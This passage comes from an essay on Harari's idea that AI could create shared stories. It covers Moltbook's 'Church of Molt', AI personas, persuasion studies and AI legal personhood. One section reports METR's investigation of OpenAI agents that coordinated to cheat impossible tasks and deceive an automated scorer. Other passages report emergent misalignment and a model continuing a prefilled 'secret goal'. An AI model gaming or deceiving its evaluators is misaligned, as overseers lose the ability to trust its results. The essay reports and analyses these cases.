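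These populations complete the second and third steps, since the agents adopt a name and use it because others use it. They don't complete the first, because the researchers supplied the list of names, the points and the pairing, and the names are letters of the alphabet, which contain no information about the world.

Still, the experiments make one of Harari's stranger ideas more plausible. In *Nexus* he predicts "inter-computer realities", conventions or entities that computers sustain by communicating with each other, as people sustain a currency. Suppose one bank's software puts the baker in a new category of risky borrower, and other banks' software copies the label because it is dangerous to lend to people whom other banks avoid. The baker then can't get a loan anywhere, even if the category was a mistake and no banker has heard of it. Blockworks quotes Harari's warning that myths of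 this kind could cause worse disasters than the witch hunts or Stalin's collectivisation. The naming game is far from showing anything on that scale, but it does demonstrate copying, and the baker's case requires little more than that.

### The Church of Molt

A week or so after Harari's speech, AI agents seemed to have founded the religion he had asked about. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Inside the New Social Media Platform for AI Agents* (2026), an introduction to the site from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a sample post that calls AIs "the new gods". Small Wars Journal's *Moltbook and the Rise of Networked AI Agents* (2026) mentions that agents invented a religion centred on memory and that one remarked, "the humans are screenshotting us".

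The religion was called Crustafarianism, or the Church of Molt. Within days, an anonymous newsletter, *Morning Brief* (2026), reported that it had 64 prophets, 198 verses of scripture and the tenet "Memory is sacred". The tenet fits its supposed believers, because an agent that runs in separate sessions keeps only what its software saves. The lobster theme came from people, since many of the agents ran on a program whose human developer had given it a lobster as a mascot.

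People may have been behind the posts. Every agent had an owner, who could tell it to found a church or could personally write the verses and post them under the agent's name. The security company Wiz, which got into Moltbook's poorly protected database, reported about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so one owner could have supplied all 64 prophets. Wiz also found that the site had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person using a short script.

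In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to measure how much people had intervened. The agents' software normally woke them at regular intervals, whereas people prompted them by hand at irregular times. Li classed only a minority of active accounts as autonomous and could not trace any of the viral episodes to a clearly autonomous account.

Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent that someone prompted at an odd hour may still have written something its owner never thought of, and one that runs on a regular schedule may be following an instruction to behave like a prophet. But the burden of proof is on anyone who cites Crustafarianism as an example of an AI religion, and the evidence so far suggests that it isn't one.

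Even if AI agents wrote every verse, it is unclear whether the Crustafarian church coordinated much of what they did. Catholics fast on certain days, marry in certain ways and give money partly because other Catholics expect it. Crustafarian agents mostly wrote about their religion. The story spread most widely among people, who shared screenshots.

### When people take up the words

Harari's forecast that machines will soon supply most of the words in people's minds has some early support, because a few words already seem to have spread from chatbots to human speech. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed about 740,000 hours of talk from some 360,000 academic YouTube videos and 770,000 podcast episodes. They compared words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", with similar words it does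 not favour. The favoured words abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had polished, so the podcasts are important because people there mostly speak without a script. The study supports Harari's view that people adopt language from AI, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to spread the word "delve". But picking up a word from a program, like picking up "awesome" from television, doesn't give a person a new belief.

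Studies of persuasion give more direct evidence about beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models and measured how far the participants' views moved. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and others reported that AI systems had out-argued champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

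These effects are large, and they suggest that people don't simply dismiss what a machine tells them. They bear only on the second step, though, because the researchers chose the causes and told the models what to argue for. An AI that is very good at promoting someone else's story hasn't yet started one of its own. The more immediate worry may be a government or company that uses AI to promote its story.

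An AI could also create a shared story without anyone promoting it. At Davos, Harari asked what happens to Judaism, which gives people authority for their knowledge of books, when the greatest expert on the books is an AI. Suppose a million believers ask the same model what a difficult verse means. It gives most of them a reading that few rabbis hold, and after some years congregations expect one another to accept it. All three steps would then have happened without anyone at the company or in the synagogues intending to change the religion.

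*The Post-Turing Condition* (Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary version of this process. It argues that a model's outputs gain social reality when people use them to make sense of things, although the model takes no part in making meaning. Believers could also refuse an AI's reading. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired Harari's session, pointed out that people still care about Usain Bolt's running although a machine could go faster, and wondered whether they would value an AI author as much as a human one. A congregation might likewise prefer a less learned rabbi who has led its funerals. The case is hypothetical so far, and it would be hard to detect because believers don't usually say where they got a reading.

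### Owners, vetoes and an imaginary judge

The strongest case so far involved no human audience. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which its agents were supposed to work alone. Each had to retrieve a secret code, called a flag, and an automatic scorer would judge the result. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another.

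METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI. The first message on the main board was a request for help, posted on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

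The agents soon had rules for marking messages with words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to pause an operation or claim a job. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], took over a dossier of work from the agent that had started the board and began assigning tasks. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Other agents passed its tasks on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it.

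The "owner" marker fits Searle's formula for money and presidents, since an agent counts as the owner of a job on the board only because the other agents go along with it. Ownership also gave agents something like rights and duties. In one exchange, an agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment that might ruin its own run, reasoning "We should obey collective". When it then tried to put the experiment off, another agent asked it to "please honor commit", and KAM1196A's reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

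The agents also shared something more like a story. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check each agent's transcript to see whether it had obtained its flag in the intended way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag through a shortcut, because they expected the scorer to find the evidence and disqualify it. Agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags. Some poisoned agents took part in risky experiments to help the rest, and hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer.

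As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check. METR says the agents "believed" in it, which here need only mean that the claim kept appearing in their reasoning and changed what they did. The story has some elements of a religion, including an unseen judge who reads everything, an impurity that nobody can remove, and members who sacrifice themselves for the group. But it was closer to a mistaken rumour about an exam than to a faith, because the agents got the idea of the check from a human paper and expected it to affect their scores.

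In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) interprets the board's rules as evidence of a social order. He uses the term "self-transcendence" to describe how agents create a convention together and then encounter it as an outside constraint. For example, a queue consists only of the people standing in it, yet each person who arrives has to join at the back. Similarly, an agent that joined on the third day found owners, vetoes and commitments already in place, and treated them as reasons to act.

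Grinbaum grants that the agents did not create this from nothing, since they had learned words like "veto", "owner" and "sacrifice" from human writing. In his view, their use of these words on each other was new. He does not go as far as calling the board a group agent. Unlike List and Pettit's loan committee, its membership kept changing and it had no single procedure for reaching decisions.

The agents may not have learned these rules from one another. They ran on a small number of OpenAI's models, so if hundreds of them used HOLD in the same way, the habit may have come from their shared training. This probably explains how the rules spread so quickly, but it does not explain the dossier that one agent passed to another, or the promise that KAM1196A kept after a reminder. A fair test would be to run copies that never see the board and check whether they use the same markers.

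The evidence also has limits. No person could read all the transcripts, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". According to a LessWrong post, *how good are slop vestigators*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" for this reason. Grinbaum adds that nobody knows how representative the quoted exchanges are, and that a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its action. The overall picture is probably still sound. The LessWrong post mentions that researchers have since found a second message board of OpenAI agents, on an obscure German wiki, so the first was not an isolated case.

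If a convention about ownership or a false belief about a judge counts as a shared story, the July board is the only case here that completed all three steps without a human promoter. It did so on a small scale, among copies of a few models over five days, as the agents pursued a passing score that people had taught them to seek. No AI system has yet made a shared story if the term requires something more like a nation or a god, which keeps its claim on members after the immediate task is over. Harari most fears an AI's own story organising people's lives, and that has not happened in any case under either definition.

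The story that spread about the board was written by people. Grinbaum notes that within days reporters were describing a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". He compares this with the Book of the Watchers, an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon before they rebel. (These Watchers are unrelated to Harari's.) The logs contain no such oath, only thousands of requests, replies and copied habits, but a founding scene is much easier to remember. Like Bender, he worries that such stories draw attention away from the people responsible.

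Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as narrative history, with "brave comrades" and three agent "civilizations" that rise and fall. Patel added the bravery in his retelling; one agent had logged only "Sacrifice rational."

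## AI personas as characters that can act

Patel turned a log of agents' messages into a tale about heroes, whereas AI companies start with a character, such as a helpful assistant called Claude, and run software that produces what the character would write or do next. Such a persona doesn't fit neatly into either of Harari's categories, agent or shared myth. People made it up, as he thinks they made up the gods, but it can act without relying on anyone who believes in it.

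### The god's lawyer and the baker's assistant

Ram Lalla's lawsuit required both a story about a god and a person to act on that story. Agarwal had to consider what the infant Rama would want done with his birthplace, and then file the papers.

The baker's ordering system has the same two parts. The story is the developer's text giving the assistant a name and a friendly manner, plus what the model learned in training about how assistants behave. The executor is the model and the software that carries out its tool calls.

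When Harari compares gods with AI systems, he is comparing a story with an executor, and the executor naturally does more. It would be fairer to compare the god with the persona, and Agarwal with the software. A persona that no machine runs can do as little as a god nobody worships, at least on Harari's view of gods. But a machine can now do the executor's job, which only people could do before.

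The same character can have both kinds of executor. In March 2024 Murray Shanahan, who works at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, had Claude 3 Opus act as the command line of an imaginary computer with divine powers. He then invoked Maitreya, the Buddha whom Buddhists expect in a future age. The model produced a speech for Maitreya that included the line "Heed my words, for a new dispensation is at hand."

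Preachers and founders of sects have spoken for Maitreya for many centuries. Shanahan chose Maitreya as the speaker in this conversation, but no person chose the words, and a Buddhist has no reason to think that Maitreya had any part in them. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the imagery of such conversations to scriptures, new religious movements, science fiction and online communities, so people had written the material long before the model assembled it.

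### Playing a part with nobody behind it

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two co-authors had already offered a way to think about such speeches, which was to treat a chatbot as something that plays a role. People can then say what the character knows or wants without attributing to the language model human traits that it lacks, just as they can say that Hamlet wants revenge without talking about the actor.

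In the simple version of this account, the model plays one character. In the fuller version, many characters remain possible at any moment, and each new stretch of text rules some of them out. For example, in a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a language model may not have settled on an object. When the user gives up, the model names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

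Role play can still cause harm. Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money gets little comfort from learning that it was only playing a part. Likewise, if a chatbot playing a purchasing clerk orders 50 kilos of flour, the baker has to pay for it.

The main difficulty is that role play normally requires a player. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, illustrate this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. An onlooker can predict much of the game equally well by supposing that the queen wants order at her court or that Roberta wants to play a convincing queen. The second supposition also works when Roberta does something so out of character that Callum stops the game to complain. The onlooker can therefore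 explain everything in the game by reference to Roberta's and Callum's minds, without supposing that the queen and the bard have minds too.

Keeling and Street argue that nobody in a chat corresponds to Roberta. Successive replies may come from several copies of a model or from several different models, and outside a conversation a model's output hardly looks like the work of a single mind. They conclude that the character itself plausibly has beliefs and desires. This relies on the stronger reading of Dennett's intentional stance, on which something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it successfully predicts its behavior. They don't claim to have shown that this reading is right, and they take no position on whether characters are conscious.

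Users may simply be imagining the character. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, defend a version of this view, in which people join in a make-believe that gives the artificial agent a life of its own, including things it does while they are away. The way chatbots are built gives this view some support. Shanahan and Singler note that the chatbots of early 2024 computed nothing between messages, so a line such as "I often think about human history" could not describe anything that happened while the user was away. They add that later releases changed this to some extent.

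Keeling and Street reply with the example of the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*. Chuck, alone on an island, paints a face on the ball, calls it Wilson and treats it as a friend. If his brother joined him and each had to predict Wilson's opinions without consulting the other, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could show either of them to be wrong. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chat persona will refuse a request can test their predictions by typing the request.

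Users' ability to check a persona's reply answers the objection that the persona exists only in the user's imagination. It also separates personas from gods as Harari understands them, since Catholics and Protestants who disagree about remarriage cannot ask God and get a reply that both sides can check. It is weaker evidence that the persona has a mind, because two people who disagree about tomorrow's weather can also wait and see.

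In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) has since qualified the word "merely" in "merely role play". He accepts that the gap between playing a part and the real thing narrows as a system gains memory and access to the world. The baker's assistant, which remembers last month's orders and places new ones, is closer to the real thing than the chatbot that spoke for Maitreya.

### How a model acquires its part

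In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic explain where an AI's persona comes from. They credit the basic idea to Shanahan and others. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants. Learning to predict text therefore makes the model able to simulate many characters. Developers then refine one of these characters by training the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, the Assistant is distinct from the model, just as David is distinct from the story's author.

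Some of the evidence comes from slips. A Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver products to a customer in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about the dangers of AI. Training a helpful assistant would hardly reward a wish to make paperclips, so the model probably drew on that writing. The "will to survive" that Harari attributes to AI could have a similar origin.

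Developers therefore edit the character more than they invent it. In a short summary of its *persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. Claude's character comes partly from the writing of millions of people who had never heard of Claude.

It is an open question whether anything besides the character chooses what the AI does. Some people picture the model as a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. At the other extreme is the view that the model is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own.

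Marks and colleagues give an example of how something in between could work. Suppose a company trains a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might play Alice most of the time but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user gets a false impression although neither character lied, and examining either character's thoughts would not reveal why.

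They also ran an experiment that is hard to reconcile with the pure operating-system view. They wrote a user message promising to toss a coin and set one of two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly prefers, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water, which is among the tasks it likes least. The text broke off just before the result, so the next word was the user's, not the Assistant's. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias towards the preferred task persisted across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. Before its assistant training, the same model gave each result about half the time.

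The Assistant's preferences had affected a line that the Assistant was not speaking. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over to every character the model plays. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which explanation is right. But it poses a problem for Keeling and Street, whose argument requires that there be nothing coherent behind the character.

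But the same researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without marking it as part of a conversation. The model treated the request as a fragment of a data file and completed the file. This is some evidence against the view that the model is a monster with plans of its own, since such a monster would presumably have used the opportunity to pursue them.

### One conversation, several machines

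David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, asks in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* what exactly a user is talking to. The model is a poor candidate because it is a list of numbers, which compute nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine is also a poor candidate because, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch has pointed out, a data centre in Vancouver may handle one step of a conversation, one in Virginia the next and one in Texas the step after that. Birch concludes that the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion.

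Chalmers looks for something that stays the same throughout a conversation. He considers a *virtual instance*, which is one model handling one conversation on whatever machines are free. But a company can switch models partway through, and the user may not notice a change of partner. He therefore settles on the *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before.

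Chalmers describes the entity a user talks to as a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something that has that belief, whether or not the system has any mental states. He admits that this standard is easy to meet, and in a passage quoted in the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he grants a quasi-belief to a robot vacuum cleaner that has a map of the flat.

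The post's main objection is that a conversation thread can continue after the character in it has gone. A user can tell a friendly assistant to play a villain, or to behave like a program that outputs only computer code. That one instruction replaces the friendly character and reverses its quasi-beliefs within the same thread. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a similar effect inside a model. In a scripted debate, two copies of a language model argued over whether they were conscious. As the model took each side in turn, its internal representation of which statements were true flipped back and forth.

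*Where is the Mind?* (2026) objects that Chalmers tolerates too much change. It defends the virtual instance even when a company switches models, so one conversation might contain two minds, one after the other.

None of this affects whether the flour arrives, because several machines can take turns carrying out one plan, just as several shifts of nurses can carry out one course of treatment. But the choice of what to count as an AI does affect how many AIs there are. Harari imagines a country recognising millions of AIs as legal persons. He could mean models, of which a company has a handful, or threads, of which a popular chatbot starts millions every day.

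### What ordered the flour

What acted when the order went out could be the persona on the baker's screen, the language model, or the whole deployed system with its tools and stored text. Harari's argument leads to a different conclusion in each case.

If the persona acted, then some stories have effects without people, and the first step of Harari's argument is false. But his conclusion would be even more startling, because networks would have gained fictional characters as members.

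If the model acts and only wears the persona as a mask, the first step of Harari's argument still holds, because the persona is a story as passive as a banknote, and the model is using it to deal with people. This is close to how Harari talks when he calls AI an alien, but there is little evidence of a schemer behind the mask.

The whole system is the best candidate for the agent, since the model needs its tools to order anything and its stored files to keep to a plan for weeks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model in a Smallville resident to the cerebral cortex, but the resident depends just as much on its files. Deleting the sentence about the Valentine's party would probably prevent the party, even with the model unchanged. The party might well go ahead if a different model of similar ability were given the same files.

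On this reading, the persona affects what the system does much as a lending policy affects what a bank does. We can check how much by changing only the description of the character and keeping the model, the tools and the baker's request the same. The character made the difference if a "thrifty assistant who enjoys a gamble" takes the cheaper flour that might come late and a "careful assistant who hates surprises" pays three euros more, but not if both place the same order.

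Four cases show how much this makes a persona differ from older characters. The entry for the god leaves out any actions that a believer may attribute to God.

| Character | What selects its next act | Who can alter the character | What ends its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A god | Trustees, priests and worshippers | Religious authorities, and believers over generations | People stop worshipping and acting in its name |
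| A detective in a novel | The novelist | The novelist, then later writers and film-makers | Readers lose interest |
| A chat persona without tools | The model and its software, in reply to a user | The developer, the user, and the people who wrote the training text | Users stop acting on what they read |
| A persona with tools | The deployed system, within its permissions | The same people, and anyone whose text the tools bring in | Someone removes the tools or stops the system, though finished orders stand |

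Arthur Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes in 1893 because he was tired of the character. Holmes could do nothing about it, but readers complained for years, and Doyle eventually brought him back.

Once its words are on the screen, a chat persona without tools is in nearly the same position as Holmes. At one point in the Maitreya conversation, the model generated a refusal to continue that cited a risk to its own integrity. Shanahan replied that this instance of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended, so nothing would follow from it. He then published the transcript and wrote about it with Singler. The conversation had many consequences, all of which came about through him and his readers.

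The persona with tools is different because some of its effects happen without a reader. If the baker's software company deletes the assistant on Thursday night, the flour it ordered still comes on Friday.

### Stories that act through the model

The table's third column includes novelists because what people write about AI can change the characters that AI systems play. Experiments now show this fairly directly.

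In a simple experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and others trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that Pangolin, a made-up assistant, responds in German. The training included no examples of anyone responding in German. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. The model behaved as the character was described, without a human reading the description and deciding to follow it.

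In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on good and bad conduct. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the researchers further trained the models as assistants. The models were small by current standards and the added documents were synthetic, so the figures may not carry over to a system like Claude.

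Narrow training can also change a character in unintended ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the resulting model's answers were malign, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Another version, trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, showed no such change.

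The persona account explains both results. It treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts by giving 95 per cent weight to a careful assistant, 4 per cent to a careless one and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The careful assistant would slip in a security hole one time in a thousand, the careless one 5 times in a hundred and the malicious one half the time. After one such example, the weights are in the ratio

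0.95 × 0.001 : 0.04 × 0.05 : 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00095 : 0.002 : 0.005,

which makes the careful assistant 12 per cent likely, the careless one 25 per cent and the malicious one 63 per cent. If the user had asked for the hole, all three characters would have supplied it, and the weights would hardly move.

On these numbers, thousands of examples would make malice nearly certain, but the actual model gave ordinary answers to the selected questions four times out of five. Marks and colleagues themselves think a strict version of this view is too strong for the evidence. But they cite Wang and others, who examined the internal activity of retrained versions of GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity that also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The bad behaviour got worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and lessened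 when they suppressed it. The retraining seems to have brought out a type of character that the model had already learned from human writing.

Harari's contrast between agents and shared myths doesn't account for stories that shape how an AI acts. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its murderous computer HAL, could affect the world only through what its audiences thought and did afterwards. The same story in a training set can change what a machine does, even though no one involved believes it. People still choose what goes into the training set, but nobody selects the text about HAL to make the baker's assistant behave like him.

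### Characters that work through people

In the best-known cases of AI personas changing events, however, people took nearly all the actions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested under the slogan "keep4o", and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026 despite further protests, and said only about one user in a thousand still chose it on a given day.

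The company's retreat is documented, but why people campaigned is less certain, because the evidence is mostly what they wrote online, and people who post about losing a friend may not be typical. Others had built their work around the model and disliked losing it without notice. Whatever their motives, GPT-4o did not have to do anything to win its reprieve, and neither did Holmes. The reprieve came about through people's beliefs about the model, or at least their affection for it.

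The campaign also counts against identifying an AI companion with Chalmers's thread. ChatGPT carried old conversations over to GPT-5, so the threads survived the change of model, but many campaigners said their companion had not survived.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* quotes Chalmers describing hundreds of emails he has received from people who believe that a new being has emerged from their conversations with an AI. They often give it a name and worry about its future. The post adds that such "awakenings" took off with a particularly flattering version of GPT-4o in early 2025. The emails show that some people form these attachments, but people who write to a famous philosopher about AI consciousness are a very unusual sample.

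In her LessWrong essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described personas that also spread. She searched hundreds of Reddit accounts and found a recurring pattern. After long conversations, usually with GPT-4o, a persona appeared that talked a lot about spirals and recursion. The user then began posting the persona's writings, including manifestos and "seeds", which are prompts that other people could paste into their own chatbots to call up a similar character.

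A rough calculation shows how much such a persona depends on its readers. Suppose each user posts one seed, 200 people see it, 1 per cent of them paste it into a chatbot, and 30 per cent of those become devoted enough to post a seed themselves. Each user then produces

200 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.6

new ones, and the persona dies out. If 2 per cent paste it, each user produces 1.2, and after ten rounds the newest group is about six times the size of the first. The outcome turns on a small change in how many strangers are curious enough to try.

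Lopez's essay is a careful collection of anecdotes, but it relies on one person's reading. She could find only the personas whose users posted, so her evidence reveals little about how common they are, and it would make personas seem inclined to spread even if most were not. "Parasitic" also suggests an aim, but a chain letter has no aims and still spreads because some of its readers copy it. Unlike a chain letter, though, a persona can answer a doubtful reader's questions.

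Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that all AI output depends entirely on human uptake for any practical standing it has, and that better models will not change that. The seeds support his view, since a seed that nobody pastes is just an odd paragraph on Reddit. The flour order fits less well, because another program took up the model's output. Fenoglio could answer that only people can make the order *count* as a purchase, with a debt that the baker has to pay. That is true, but the sacks were on the van before any person had considered whether the order was a purchase.

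Harari is right that a persona, unlike a god or a currency, can act without a believer choosing to act for it. He leaves out that people wrote the character and can rewrite it, and that it often needs them to have any effect outside the conversation. How much it needs them depends on its tools. If somebody gave one of Lopez's spiral personas a Reddit account and permission to post, it would no longer need a devoted user to publish its seeds. It would still need strangers to paste them, unless its readers were also agents, as most of the accounts on Moltbook were supposed to be.

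## What AI still needs from human belief and law

The baker's AI assistant can order flour without anyone reading its words and acting on them, but the purchase still depends on people. The supplier ships the flour because the account belongs to the baker, whom the law recognises as an owner and a debtor. The baker lets the system choose the supplier because he trusts it, and somebody pays to keep the computers running. An AI system therefore depends on legal recognition, trust and resources, and it can have one without the others. For example, a chatbot that millions of people trust owns nothing, and a trading program that controls a fortune still stops when its operator cuts the power.

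### Skill without legal standing

At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch, Harari said that AIs can "function as persons". In July he told El País that an AI cannot hold a bank account because it has no legal standing. Infobae reports that he thought AI could control the world's financial system within five to ten years, but only if current regulations, which prevent this, change.

The two remarks are compatible if the first is about skill and the second about status. A teenager may drive well and still have no licence. In Searle's terms, owning an account is a status function, so an AI could own an account only if bankers, judges and officials accepted it as an owner. The AI could not give itself that status, however clever it became, although it might persuade people to grant it.

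Harari exaggerates how much an AI's lack of legal status prevents. He said that giving an AI millions of dollars and telling it to make more is not allowed now, but an investor can already let a program trade through the investor's own account. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents". Such a contract can be valid even if no person knew what the programs were doing. It binds the people or companies who use the programs, but an AI cannot keep the profit itself.

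In July 2024 the American investor Marc Andreessen sent 50,000 dollars in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. That autumn a stranger issued a joke cryptocurrency inspired by the bot's posts. The bot promoted it, and the coins people had sent to the bot's wallet were soon worth more than a million dollars on paper. Some journalists called the bot the first AI millionaire. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, and the coins had a price only because buyers hoped other buyers would want them.

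If an AI could own such a wallet outright, no person would have the right to take the money back. Harari has such ownership in mind when he predicts, as El Cronista reports, that the richest person in the United States will soon be an AI and that countries will be divided over whether to recognise AIs as legal persons.

### What three American states forbid

Some American states have already answered the question Harari put to the leaders at Davos. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a section of the state code, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. AI was not the main source of controversy. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that the Senate passed the bill 19 to 6 along party lines,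 and that a national environmental group asked the governor to veto it.

Idaho's code similarly denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. At committee hearings in 2022, state representative Tammy Nichols brought up a tree that owns itself, an orangutan with personhood and a robot brothel. In 2023, North Dakota instead excluded AI, animals and the environment from its general legal definition of a "person".

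None of these laws takes personhood away from companies. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organisations. Utah's ban defines "legal personhood" to cover the rights and obligations of an individual and of "a person other than an individual", such as a company (Utah Legislature, 2024). So an AI in Utah cannot have even the limited rights that a company has, but the ban's list doesn't include a company that takes all its decisions from an AI.

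The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that people could exploit this gap. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), he describes someone who founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement binding the company to a program's decisions, and then resigns as its last member. The company would have no human owner but would keep its bank account and its right to sue. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, partly because he doubted that courts would read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended. Bayern's scheme therefore depends on judges, who could refuse to recognise the company.

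### Argentina's automated companies

Harari cites Argentina as an example of a country moving towards AI personhood. According to Infobae, he spoke in July as if the government had already authorised companies run by non-human entities, but it had only sent Congress a bill. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports that the bill went to Congress in late May. President Javier Milei promoted it in the Financial Times a few days later, under the title "Argentina invites AI to break free".

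Harari answered in the same newspaper on 8 June. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes his reply at length. He writes that he had warned at Davos that governments might one day make AIs legal persons, but never imagined it would happen four months later. He compares legal personhood to a master key because it would give AI agents access to the financial, economic and political systems all at once. He says the new companies could buy, hire, sue and donate to campaigns without any human intervening or bearing responsibility.

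Article 14 of the Argentine government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an "Automated Company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. But Article 1 still requires one or more persons to found a company and contribute to it, and Article 3 makes the company, not the software, the legal person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* also says that a program like ChatGPT would not acquire legal personality. It mentions an analysis by computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, who concluded that the version sent to the Senate would let AI agents fill a company's board.

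Harari's worry still applies despite this correction. If an AI made every decision for a company, it could use the company's bank account and lawyers much as it would use its own. The human founder might be listed in a register but never look at what the company did.

His best argument is about punishment. He points out that human chief executives fear prison as well as bankruptcy, whereas nobody can imprison an AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company owns 5 million dollars and could make another 10 million by fraud, with a one in ten chance that the authorities catch it. If they do, they fine it 200 million. The company can't pay more than it has, so it loses 15 million and closes. Its expected wealth after the fraud is

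0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 0 = 13.5 million dollars,

against 5 million if it stays honest. Raising the fine to a billion would change nothing. A human director might still refuse, because one chance in ten of going to prison is a lot to risk for somebody else's profit. An AI whose only goal was the company's wealth would go ahead.

Harari adds that an AI executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it, since bankruptcy would end its existence. This assumes that the AI has a will to survive, which is doubtful, but the calculation works without that assumption. It does depend on the company having few assets. The draft permits this, since Article 14 makes an automated company liable with its own assets and Article 30 lets the members set its capital as they like. However, Article 3 allows judges to hold a company's members or controllers liable when someone uses the company to break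 the law, so a founder who set up the fraud would still risk liability if he could be found.

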